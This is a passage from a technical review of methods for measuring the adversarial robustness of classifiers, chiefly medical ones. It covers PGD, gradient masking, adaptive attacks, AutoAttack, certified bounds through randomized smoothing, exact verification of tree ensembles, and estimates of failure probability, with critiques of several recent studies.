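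PGD doesn't always find the largest loss, because a complicated model's loss can have many local peaks. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different peaks, but of similar height. The researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist.

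They also used PGD to build a defence called adversarial training, in which the model learns from new adversarial examples generated throughout training. This directly lowers an estimate of the worst-case risk. Adversarial training remains one of the few defences that later attacks have not broken.

### Why a real attack gives only an upper bound

Let $r_i = 1$ if the model answers case $i$ correctly under every allowed change, and $r_i = 0$ otherwise. The true robust accuracy on a test set of $n$ cases is

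$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i .$$

An attack $a$ tries one allowed change on each case. Let $r_i^{a} = 1$ if the model is right after that change, and 0 otherwise. A model that is right under every allowed change is also right under the one the attack tried, so $r_i \le r_i^{a}$ for every case. Averaging over cases gives $R \le R_a$, where $R_a$ is accuracy under the attack.

The proof requires only that the attack stay within the budget. It therefore holds for a weak attack too, but $R_a$ then overstates the model's robustness. If the attack changes nothing, $R_a$ equals clean accuracy.

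Combining attacks tightens the bound, provided that the tester does so case by case:

$$R \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_a r_i^{a} \;\le\; \min_a R_a .$$

Suppose one attack makes a model misclassify only cases 1 to 40 out of 100, and another makes it misclassify only cases 31 to 70. Accuracy is 60% under each attack, but the model classifies only 30% of cases correctly under both. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the 30% figure, which is calculated case by case.

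A higher score under attack does not always mean a more robust model. If model A scores 60% under PGD and model B scores 50%, B may still be more robust, because both figures are upper bounds on accuracy under the worst allowed changes, and PGD may simply work badly on A. A lower bound requires a proof that covers every allowed change. Generalising to other patients also introduces sampling error, which is about 3 percentage points either way for a result of 45% on 1,000 cases.

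### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. Suppose a hospital's software rounds a patient's age to the nearest ten before computing a risk score. A tiny change in age usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change the age. Yet moving the age from 64.9 to 65.1 changes the rounded value from 60 to 70. PGD would miss this change, but someone who tried a few ages would find it.

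Masking can also come from ordinary arithmetic. A classifier gives each class $i$ a score $z_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_i$. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$, and its gradient is

$$(p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

If $p_y$ is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, every coefficient becomes zero. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing any decisions. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports this problem in a 2019 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. Croce and Hein's improved version of PGD, using cross-entropy, lowered the defence's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, whereas a combination of attacks lowered it to 40.22%. Dividing the scores by a constant gave PGD usable gradients again.

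In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of those seven completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and partly broke the seventh.

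Athalye and colleagues used a different remedy for each cause of masking. Where a defence contained a step without a useful gradient, such as rounding, they ran the real step forwards but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. In the age example, the attacker would compute the gradient as if the rounded age were the exact age. Where a defence altered its input at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Where a defence ran a long internal loop that made gradients vanish or explode, they rewrote the problem in other variables to avoid the loop.

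### Checks on the attack

An attack that works properly should not produce certain results, such as the higher robust accuracy that Ghamizi and colleagues measured at a larger budget. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of this kind, and Carlini and colleagues added other checks. The table gives the most useful ones.

| Check | Expected result | Likely fault if it fails |
|---|---|---|
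| Compare PGD with a one-step attack | PGD succeeds at least as often | PGD is stuck at a poor local peak |
| Double the number of steps | Almost no additional successes | The attack stopped too early |
| Compare white-box with black-box attacks | White-box attacks succeed at least as often | Masked gradients |
| Try 10,000 or more random changes per case | No errors that PGD missed | Masked gradients |
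| Increase the budget | Success rises until it reaches 100% | A faulty attack or a faulty count |
| Remove the defence | The attack succeeds | A bug in the attack |

Some claims of robustness can be ruled out without running an attack. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the budget allows each pixel to change by up to 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

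*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) gives an example of how results should change with the budget. Durgule trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD from three random starts.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Under PGD, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
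| Adversarial, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Doubling the budget ruined the accuracy of the second network, which had trained against smaller changes. The undefended network had already lost all its accuracy at the smaller budget, so its flat line is expected. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 5 to 7 points. Carlini and colleagues warn that such a loss may be unacceptable where attacks are rare and the errors they cause do little harm.

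Durgule also argues that the loss during an attack is a poor guide to robustness, because the two defended networks had similar losses despite a 60-point gap in accuracy. But this compares results from different attack budgets, since the losses were measured at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, where the two networks' accuracies were close, and the gap appears only at 0.2.

Passing every check does not show that a defence works. Carlini and colleagues say that some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy their whole list. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) concluded that masking can also occur without the five warning signs, which other researchers had begun to use as a sufficient test. Their paper, *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied defences that add random noise inside the network.

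### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs or adjusts for a particular model or defence. The tester considers why the defence might stop existing attacks, then looks for a way around it. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share of new defences whose inventors tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

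Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them, within the threat models their developers had stated. Almost all the developers had tried adaptive attacks, but many had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The developers accepted that the new attacks worked in every case but one, where they did not reply.

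The successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced. Several defences had many components but depended on only one or two, so Tramèr and colleagues attacked those. Other evaluations had used a loss that was a poor proxy for a successful attack, so even maximising it perfectly might not cause an error. For defences meant to detect adversarial examples, a good method was to choose a normal image from another class and alter the input until the network's internal representation of it matched that image's, which left the detector little basis for telling them apart.

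One of the thirteen defenses, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps only its $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. A small change in the input alters which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is of little use to an attacker. Attacks that don't depend on exact gradients can still succeed.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. This is awkward for a hospital or regulator, because the credibility of a robustness figure depends on how skilled the testers were and how hard they tried. A report should at least describe which attacks the testers designed for this model and which ones failed.

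### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, and proposed it as a minimum test for any new defence.

Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which chooses its own step size. It begins with steps of $2\varepsilon$, large enough to cross the whole allowed range, and reviews progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and restarts from the best point so far. The version called APGD-CE uses cross-entropy. APGD-DLR uses the difference of logits ratio, which in its basic form is

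$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying every score by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so the rescaling that defeats cross-entropy has no effect on it.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error instead of the largest loss within a fixed budget. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box search that makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses the model's scores but no gradients, and makes up to 5,000 queries per image. AutoAttack counts a case as broken if any of the four succeeds.

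Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-test 49 published models that have no random components. Robust accuracy was lower than in the original paper for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than one from an attack that needed much more computation. They also tested nine randomised models, averaging over repeated runs. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all nine, by more than 10 points for seven of them.

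The table gives accuracies in per cent for four of the models, all tested on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attack budget was about 8/255 for each model.

| Defence | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
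| Atzmon and colleagues, 2019 | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| k-Winners-Take-All, 2020 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Pang and colleagues, 2020 | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |

Adversarial training lost only three points. On k-Winners-Take-All, the gradient-free search did better than all three gradient-based attacks, a warning sign of gradient masking. FAB failed completely on that model. A tester who used only APGD-CE on the last model would have reported almost 90% robust accuracy, when the true figure is zero.

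APGD-DLR was the most dependable of the four, never falling more than 12 points short of the best attack on any model. The worst shortfalls of the other three ranged from 59 to 89 points. However, the ratio requires at least three classes, and the version in AutoAttack, which aims at chosen wrong classes, requires four because it also uses the fourth-largest score. Many clinical models have two outputs, disease and no disease, so the standard suite cannot run on them unchanged. A tester could instead use the plain difference between the two scores as the loss, but should then check for the rescaling problem by hand.

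### Leaderboards and tests of the attacks themselves

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that lists each defended model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best-known robust accuracy. It covered more than 120 models in 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), which used it to test a method for assembling attack suites automatically. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, lists ten of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models, with robust accuracies from 43.21% to 71.07% at a budget of 8/255. The highest figure at that budget in the 2020 re-test was 59.53%. Robust accuracy has improved slowly, and even the best of the ten models misclassifies more than a quarter of small photographs under changes that people hardly notice. A ranking on CIFAR-10 gives little guidance on how a mammogram classifier would behave.

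Accuracy measured under AutoAttack is still an upper bound on robust accuracy. Talluri's literature survey mentions a later attack, by Guo and colleagues, that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It also reports that the measured robustness of defences that use a generative model to clean images before classification fell sharply once testers computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough random draws. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that adversarial training still works against adaptive attacks, but that it takes a lot of computation for large models and does not protect against types of change that were not included in training.

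The software that runs an attack can also be at fault. Cinà and colleagues describe AttackBench, a benchmark that rates attacks instead of models. It gives every attack the same number of queries and plots the model's accuracy under that attack at each perturbation budget. A second curve shows the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each budget. An attack's optimality score depends on the area between the two curves, scaled so that an attack that matches the lowest accuracy at every budget scores 1, or 100%.

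Cinà and colleagues ran 102 attacks on nine networks and measured each attack's optimality by comparing it with the best attack found so far, so even a score of 100% would not rule out a stronger attack. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, the widely used ART, partly because the two versions used different losses and numbers of restarts. A hospital that used the weaker version would get a better robustness figure for the same model, even though the attack had the same name.

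*AUTO-ART* is also the name of Talluri's open-source testing program, which is meant to save computing time by screening models before it attacks them. One screen, the Robustness Diagnostic Index, measures how far apart the classes lie inside the network relative to the spread within each class. It takes about 12 seconds per model, against 360 for AutoAttack. Of the 45 pairs among the ten RobustBench models, the index puts 42 in the same order as robust accuracy does. This makes it useful for deciding which models to test first, but it doesn't bound robust accuracy because it involves no attack.

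The program's screen for gradient masking is less convincing. It mainly flags models whose average gradient size exceeds 0.1. But vanishing gradients are a common cause of masking, and this signal would miss a model like the one by Atzmon and colleagues, whose average would be close to zero. The screen also flagged two leaderboard models, and one of them, a fast form of adversarial training, shows no sign of masking in Croce and Hein's results. The gradient-based APGD-CE reduced its accuracy to 45.90%, while the gradient-free Square Attack reduced it only to 53.32%, as expected when gradients are not masked. Talluri reports that the screen detects 92% of known cases of masking, but there were only 12 such cases, and Talluri chose the threshold to reach that rate on them.

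Language-model agents might eventually automate the breaking of defences, which Tramèr and colleagues thought nobody could do. Talluri cites a 2025 benchmark in which the best agent broke 75% of simplified defences but only 13% of defences in researchers' real code. Agents have become much better at long software tasks since then, so the 13% figure is probably out of date.

### A test with 3,500 attacks on medical images

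*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest comparisons of attacks on medical images. The team tested four convolutional networks, which analyse an image by building up from small neighbourhoods of pixels, and three vision transformers, which relate distant parts of the image from the start. The images came from four public datasets: tissue slides in nine classes, skin lesions in seven, retinal images in five, and chest X-rays with 14 possible findings.

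They ran seven attacks at five budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. For each combination, they computed the attack on one model and applied the altered images to every model of the same type, which gave 2,240 results for convolutional networks and 1,260 for transformers. A result counted as white-box if the attack was computed on the model being tested and as black-box otherwise.

Success barely moved while the budget grew 16-fold.

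| Models | White-box success | Black-box success |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 93.1% to 94.1% | 75.5% to 79.0% |
| Vision transformers | 99.5% to 100.0% | 91.4% to 92.8% |

Curl and colleagues conclude that attack success is not linked to the size of the perturbation or to the visible damage to the image. They recommend reporting all three.

A faulty count would also produce a flat curve. Curl and colleagues used models trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and did not train them further on any medical task. They counted an attack as successful whenever the model's answer was wrong afterwards, even if it had been wrong before. The success rate at a budget of zero is therefore the model's ordinary error rate. Without any attack, a model that guesses among equally likely classes is wrong 88.9% of the time with nine classes, 85.7% with seven and 80% with five.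 If the models kept their original 1,000 everyday categories, they would be wrong almost every time.

Clean accuracy would settle the matter, but neither the text nor the tables of the paper report it.

The other results fit this reading. In the black-box setting, six of the seven attacks, from one-step FGSM to far more elaborate methods, scored between 80.5% and 81.4%. Such different attacks seldom score so alike unless the models were already making most of the errors before the attack. The seventh attack scored 92.3% and combined gradients from all the models of one type. Every target was one of those models, so the attack appears to have used the target's own gradients, which makes the black-box label doubtful.

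Ordinary errors cannot fully explain the published percentages, because white-box attacks with many steps reached at least 97.7%. If the models were wrong on 80% of unaltered images, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would classify 200 of 1,000 correctly before any attack. A white-box result of 97.7% would leave 23 right, so the attack would have flipped 177 of the 200, a true success rate of 88.5%. A black-box result of 81% would leave 190 right, so the attack would have flipped 10, a true success rate of 5%. The published percentages would then make a nearly useless attack look almost as strong as a very effective one.

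Part of the flatness may be legitimate, because undefended models often fail completely at the smallest budget, as Durgule's network did. The transformers' white-box success rates are 99.5% or more, which leaves almost no room to rise. This doesn't explain the black-box success rates, which stay between 75.5% and 79.0%.

The correlations add little. Curl and colleagues report a rank correlation of exactly −1 between $\ell_2$ size and the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image quality. For images with the same dimensions and brightness range, this ratio is by definition a decreasing function of $\ell_2$ size, so the correlation must be −1. The correlation between attack success and $\ell_2$ size was 0.03, but a success rate that hardly varies with the budget cannot correlate strongly with it, whatever the reason.

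The study therefore does not show that attack success is independent of perturbation size. To test that claim, researchers would need to train the models on the medical tasks, report clean accuracy, and count only attacks on answers that were initially correct. They would also need to include budgets below 2/255, because success counted this way is zero at a budget of zero and must rise at some larger budget.

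Curl and colleagues also found transformers easier to attack than convolutional networks on all four datasets. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues had found the opposite in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (2022), where they trained both types of network to classify tumours from tissue slides. The two types did equally well on unaltered images, but the transformers were far more robust to both white-box and black-box attacks. The 2022 study is better evidence because its models could do the task before the attacks. It still compares upper bounds on robustness, though, and researchers had developed most of the common attacks on convolutional networks, so attacks adapted to transformers could narrow the gap.

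## Distance to failure, proven guarantees and failure probability

Robust accuracy at a single budget depends on the budget the tester chooses and, if it is measured with an attack, on how good the attack is. A patient whose prediction flips just beyond the budget counts the same as one whose prediction never flips. Testers can avoid some of these problems by measuring the distance to the nearest error, proving that no error exists within some distance, or estimating how often random changes cause an error.

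### The smallest change that causes an error

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, define the minimal adversarial perturbation of a patient with data $x$ and correct answer $y$ as

$$r^{*}(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq y,$$

where $f$ is the model. If the model already misclassifies the patient, the distance is zero. *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning in Cardiology*, a review, instead measures the distance to any change in the model's own prediction, which gives a model credit for staying wrong. The review also finds that few cardiovascular studies offer robustness guarantees or test their models with attacks.

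Two models with the same average distance can differ in robust accuracy. Suppose models A and B both classify every patient correctly. Every patient has a distance of 0.05 under A, while under B half have a distance of 0.01 and half 0.09, so both averages are 0.05. At a budget of 0.02, robust accuracy is 100% for A and 50% for B, but at 0.06 it is 0% for A and still 50% for B.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposes replacing single-budget scores with a robustness curve, which avoids this problem. The curve plots the share of cases with an error within distance $\varepsilon$ against $\varepsilon$. Subtracting that share from one gives robust accuracy, which equals clean accuracy when the budget is zero and never rises as the budget grows.

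The curves of real models cross too. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) attacked several published CIFAR-10 models with PGD in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*. The table shows the models' error rates converted to robust accuracy.

| Training | $\varepsilon$ = 1/255 | $\varepsilon$ = 4/255 | $\varepsilon$ = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
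| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |

Adversarial training is five points better at the smallest budget and 19 points worse at the largest, so reporting only one budget could make either method look better. Of 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported a single budget. These curves come from attacks, so the true curves may be lower.

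Risse and colleagues also found curves that bend near the budget used in training. This could mean that training had pushed the errors just past the distance at which researchers would test, which would improve a score measured only at that budget.

Each curve applies to one measure of distance. By the $\ell_2$ norm, the score from the first section, which has 30 weights of 0.2, is about as robust as a score with a single weight of 1.1. For a patient 1.0 above the threshold, both distances are 0.91. By the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the distance is 0.17 for the first score and 0.91 for the second. Choosing the norm and the relevant stretch of the curve requires knowledge of the measurements, such as how much a blood result varies when a laboratory repeats the test.

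### Randomized smoothing

An attack can only put an upper limit on the distance to an error. Certification instead produces a certified radius, a distance within which the prediction provably cannot change. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) presents a certification method that works for a classifier of any size or design.

The method builds a new classifier $g$ from an existing one, $f$. The answer of $g$ is the class that $f$ returns most often when random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every input value, disturbs the image. To certify one image, a tester does the following:

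1. Make 100 noisy copies and take the most common answer as the candidate class.
2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often $f$ returns that class.
3. Turn the count into $\underline{p_A}$, a lower confidence limit on the probability of the candidate class. In the standard set-up, the limit has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If $\underline{p_A}$ exceeds one half, return the class and its radius. Otherwise abstain.

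If $\overline{p_B}$ is an upper limit on the probability of the runner-up class, the radius in the $\ell_2$ norm is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A}) - \Phi^{-1}(\overline{p_B})\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With two classes, $\overline{p_B} = 1 - \underline{p_A}$ and the formula shrinks to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$.

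The proof rests on the fact that moving an image slightly also moves its whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. Most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, on which $f$ usually gave the candidate class. The worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. There, a change of length $\|\delta\|_2$ lowers the probability of the candidate class from $\underline{p_A}$ to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A}) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

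which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

For a two-class model with $\sigma = 0.25$ and a top-class probability of at least 0.99, the certified radius is $0.25 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.99) = 0.25 \times 2.326 = 0.58$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each value by $0.58/\sqrt{150{,}528} = 0.0015$. If the values run from 0 to 1, this is less than half a grey level, which is 1/255, or 0.0039. The attacker could instead change only 100 values, each by 15 grey levels. The invisible attack by Finlayson and colleagues could change every value by up to 0.02. On an image of this size, that allows a total change of length 7.8, about 13 times the certified radius.

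More certainty about the top class increases the radius only a little. Even if the model assigns all 100,000 copies to the same class, the radius at this noise level cannot exceed about 0.95. Increasing $\sigma$ raises this limit but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 67% accuracy with $\sigma = 0.25$ and certified 49% of images as correct out to a radius of 0.5. With $\sigma = 1$, accuracy fell to 44%, and they certified 12% out to a radius of 3.

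The guarantee applies only to $g$, so it does not cover a hospital that deploys $f$ without the noise. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware. An ordinary prediction with 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, but $g$ then abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can also make $g$ abstain without leaving the certified radius, by bringing the top two classes close to a tie. If every abstention goes to a clinician, these attacks cause delays and extra work, which may be the aim of someone trying to disrupt the service.

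### Certified results on medical images

Certified accuracy is the share of test cases that the model gets right with a certified radius of at least a stated size. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the following certified accuracies for plain randomized smoothing on two medical datasets.

| Images | Noise $\sigma$ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 |
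|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.25 | 77.4% | 43.5% |
| Chest X-rays | 1.0 | 66.4% | 42.9% |
| Skin lesions | 0.25 | 94.6% | 53.2% |
| Skin lesions | 1.0 | 84.7% | 54.3% |

At the lower noise level, certified accuracy was 34 percentage points lower at radius 0.5 than at radius 0 on X-rays, and 41 points lower on skin lesions. Increasing the noise fourfold barely changed certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and lowered accuracy at radius 0 by about ten points. Some of the uncertified cases may still be robust, since a failed certification doesn't show whether a case is robust.

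Dhar and colleagues' own method certified 61.9% of X-rays at the same radius and lower noise level. They offer a second guarantee based on the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change to its input. They show that each block of the network at most doubles a change, then conclude that a whole stack of blocks does the same. But the doublings multiply, so ten blocks could magnify a change 1,024 times. Unless something else in the network prevents this, the second guarantee is much too strong.

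The word "certified" also needs checking in *CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026), which aims to bound how much an attack can damage calibration on 11 medical image tasks. This is useful because an attacker could leave a diagnosis unchanged and still make the model far too confident in it. *CalCErt* groups predictions by confidence and bounds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. To limit how far confidence can move, it uses the gradient at the original image, but the gradient may be much larger a short distance away. Its term for the change in accuracy is a standard allowance for sampling error, which does not limit what an attacker can do.

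The bounds held in 90% to 99% of groups when the test images resembled the calibration images, and in fewer under distribution shift. That makes them useful predictions, much more reliable than the two baselines, which held in fewer than half of the groups. But they are not proofs, because an attack stronger than expected could make them fail. Fillioux and colleagues call the work exploratory.

### Linear scores and tree ensembles

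Many clinical risk models are simple enough for a tester to compute the distance to the nearest error exactly. For a linear score, the $\ell_\infty$ distance is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights, and the $\ell_2$ distance is the margin divided by the square root of the sum of squared weights. The distance is harder to compute for tree ensembles, but they matter because practitioners often prefer them for tabular data, the usual form of data about individuals, as *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) notes.

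A decision tree compares features with thresholds, one after another, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature. Chen and colleagues measure the distance from the patient's input to the box of every leaf with a different prediction, then take the smallest.

Suppose a decision tree uses age and lactate, both scaled from 0 to 1. It classifies patients up to age 0.65 as high-risk if their lactate exceeds 0.50, and older patients as high-risk if their lactate exceeds 0.25. A patient with an age of 0.60 and a lactate of 0.30 is therefore low-risk. Raising lactate by 0.20 would bring the patient to the high-risk threshold, but so would raising age by only 0.05, because the patient's lactate is already high enough for the older group. The distance to an error is the smaller of these changes,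 0.05.

Random forests and gradient-boosted models add up the outputs of many trees. With $K$ trees of $n$ leaves each, there are up to $n^K$ combinations of leaves. Finding the exact distance to failure is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every such problem. Chen and colleagues compute a lower bound by taking, from each tree, the leaf that pushes the total furthest towards the wrong answer, among those an allowed change to the input could reach. If the sum of these leaves does not change the decision, no allowed change can. The bound may be below the true distance because a single input may not be able to reach all the chosen leaves, for instance if one requires an age under 50 and another an age over 60. Merging trees into small groups and discarding impossible combinations tightens the bound.

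In their results on two small medical datasets, a certified lower bound and the distance found by an attack both come close to the exact distance. The figures are average $\ell_\infty$ distances, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1.

| Gradient-boosted model | Certified lower bound | Exact distance | Upper bound from attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, ordinary training | 0.208 | 0.210 | 0.221 |
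| Breast cancer, robust training | 0.399 | 0.400 | 0.404 |
| Diabetes, ordinary training | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.064 |
| Diabetes, robust training | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.137 |

On the ordinary diabetes model, the attack overstated the distance by about 30%. For a measurement with a range of 200 units, the attack would give a distance of 13 units when the true distance is 10. The exact calculation was also faster, taking 0.06 seconds per patient against 1.7 for the attack, so there is little reason to rely on an attack alone for a model of this size. The exact calculation can be much slower on larger ensembles. On HIGGS, a physics dataset, it took 68 minutes per case, while the lower bound took 1.3 seconds.

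Accuracy figures form the same kind of bracket. If a tester proves that the model is right for 70 of 100 patients under every allowed change, and it stays right for 80 under an attack, robust accuracy lies between 70% and 80%. Both results must refer to the same model and the same allowed changes. Dhar and colleagues also report 86.9% accuracy on chest X-rays under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, but this does not form a bracket with their certified 61.9%, because the certificate covers $\ell_2$ changes.

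Chen and colleagues' method accepts any box of allowed changes, which suits clinical tables. A tester could let potassium vary by the laboratory's measurement error and keep sex fixed. A box cannot express the link between height, weight and body mass index, so it will include some impossible records. A proof for the whole box also covers the valid records, but the nearest error may be a record no patient could have.

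Other tools use a logical solver for the whole problem. The one in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) either proves that a prediction is robust or returns a counterexample. In its tests, a model's confidence was a poor guide to robustness, so a clinician cannot assume that a prediction made with 95% confidence is harder to flip than one made with 80%.

Solvers can also check some neural networks. *Vancomycert* (Sirman et al., 2026) applies one to a network in a drug-delivery system. It distinguishes robustness properties from safety properties, which require the output to stay in a safe region for every input in a stated domain. For a dosing model, a safety property might be that no plausible combination of weight and kidney function leads to a dose above a fixed limit. Proving this requires no test patients, but the solver can only handle properties that can be written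 as linear constraints.

### The probability of failure under random changes

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, argue that most applications can tolerate some risk and that a yes-or-no proof reveals too little about a network that is not perfectly robust. They choose a probability distribution $p$ over the allowed changes and estimate

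$$P_{\text{fail}}(x) = \Pr_{\delta \sim p}\big[f(x+\delta) \neq y\big].$$

The simplest way to estimate the failure probability is to draw random changes and count the errors. If $n$ independent draws produce no errors, the failure probability is below $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ with 95% confidence. For 3,000 draws, this bound is 0.0998%, or about 1 in 1,000. It applies to a single patient if all the draws are changes to that patient's data. With one draw for each of 3,000 randomly chosen patients, it applies only to the average over patients, and a few of them could still have a high failure rate.

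Plain counting would need millions of draws to detect a one-in-a-million failure, so Webb and colleagues use multi-level splitting, which breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones. The tester draws 1,000 random changes, keeps the 100 that bring the model closest to an error, copies them until there are 1,000 again, and shifts each copy at random without letting it move back past the level already reached. If six rounds each keep a tenth of the changes and those kept in the last round cause errors, the estimated probability is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. Finding a failure proves that failures exist, but finding none is only statistical evidence that they are rare.

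The failure probabilities for individual patients must be combined into one score for the model. One option is to average them. Another is to count the share of cases whose failure probability stays below a chosen tolerance. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) uses this second measure because it aims for models that withstand most changes instead of all of them. As the tolerance shrinks, the measure approaches ordinary robust accuracy.

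In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 229 models, including these two CIFAR-10 networks, under both random and worst-case changes. The last two columns show how often each network still classified an image correctly under uniform random noise, counting only images it classified correctly without the noise.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.08 |
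|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.00% | 97.64% | 76.19% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 97.89% |

*PRBench* concludes that adversarial training improves resistance to random noise "for free". The benefit looks larger than it is because the paper's score counts only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. Multiplying that score by clean accuracy gives the share of all images that the network gets right both with and without noise. At the smaller noise level, this share is 92.6% for ordinary training and 83.5% for adversarial training, so the undefended network is the better choice if nobody is attacking. At the larger noise level, adversarial training does better, with 82.1% against 72.3% for ordinary training.

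*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applied the same protocol to slides of colorectal tissue in nine classes. A ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 90.68%. Its probability of a correct answer was 66.03% under random defocus and 40.20% under random motion blur. The larger ResNet-50 did about the same under motion blur, at 40.74%. If these probabilities again cover only slides the model classified correctly before blurring, ResNet-18 was right both before and under motion blur on only about 36% of all slides. The paper does not specify how strong the blurs were, so a laboratory cannot tell whether its own scanner ever produces them.

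### Accidents and adversaries

Failure probability is usually the right measure for accidents, provided that the random changes resemble real ones. Uniform noise on every pixel is easy to generate but rarely resembles the effect of a dirty lens or a typing error. A hospital could estimate a better distribution of changes from repeated blood tests or corrected records. It should also multiply the failure probability by the number of cases, since a rate of 0.1% over 100,000 scans a year means 100 failures.

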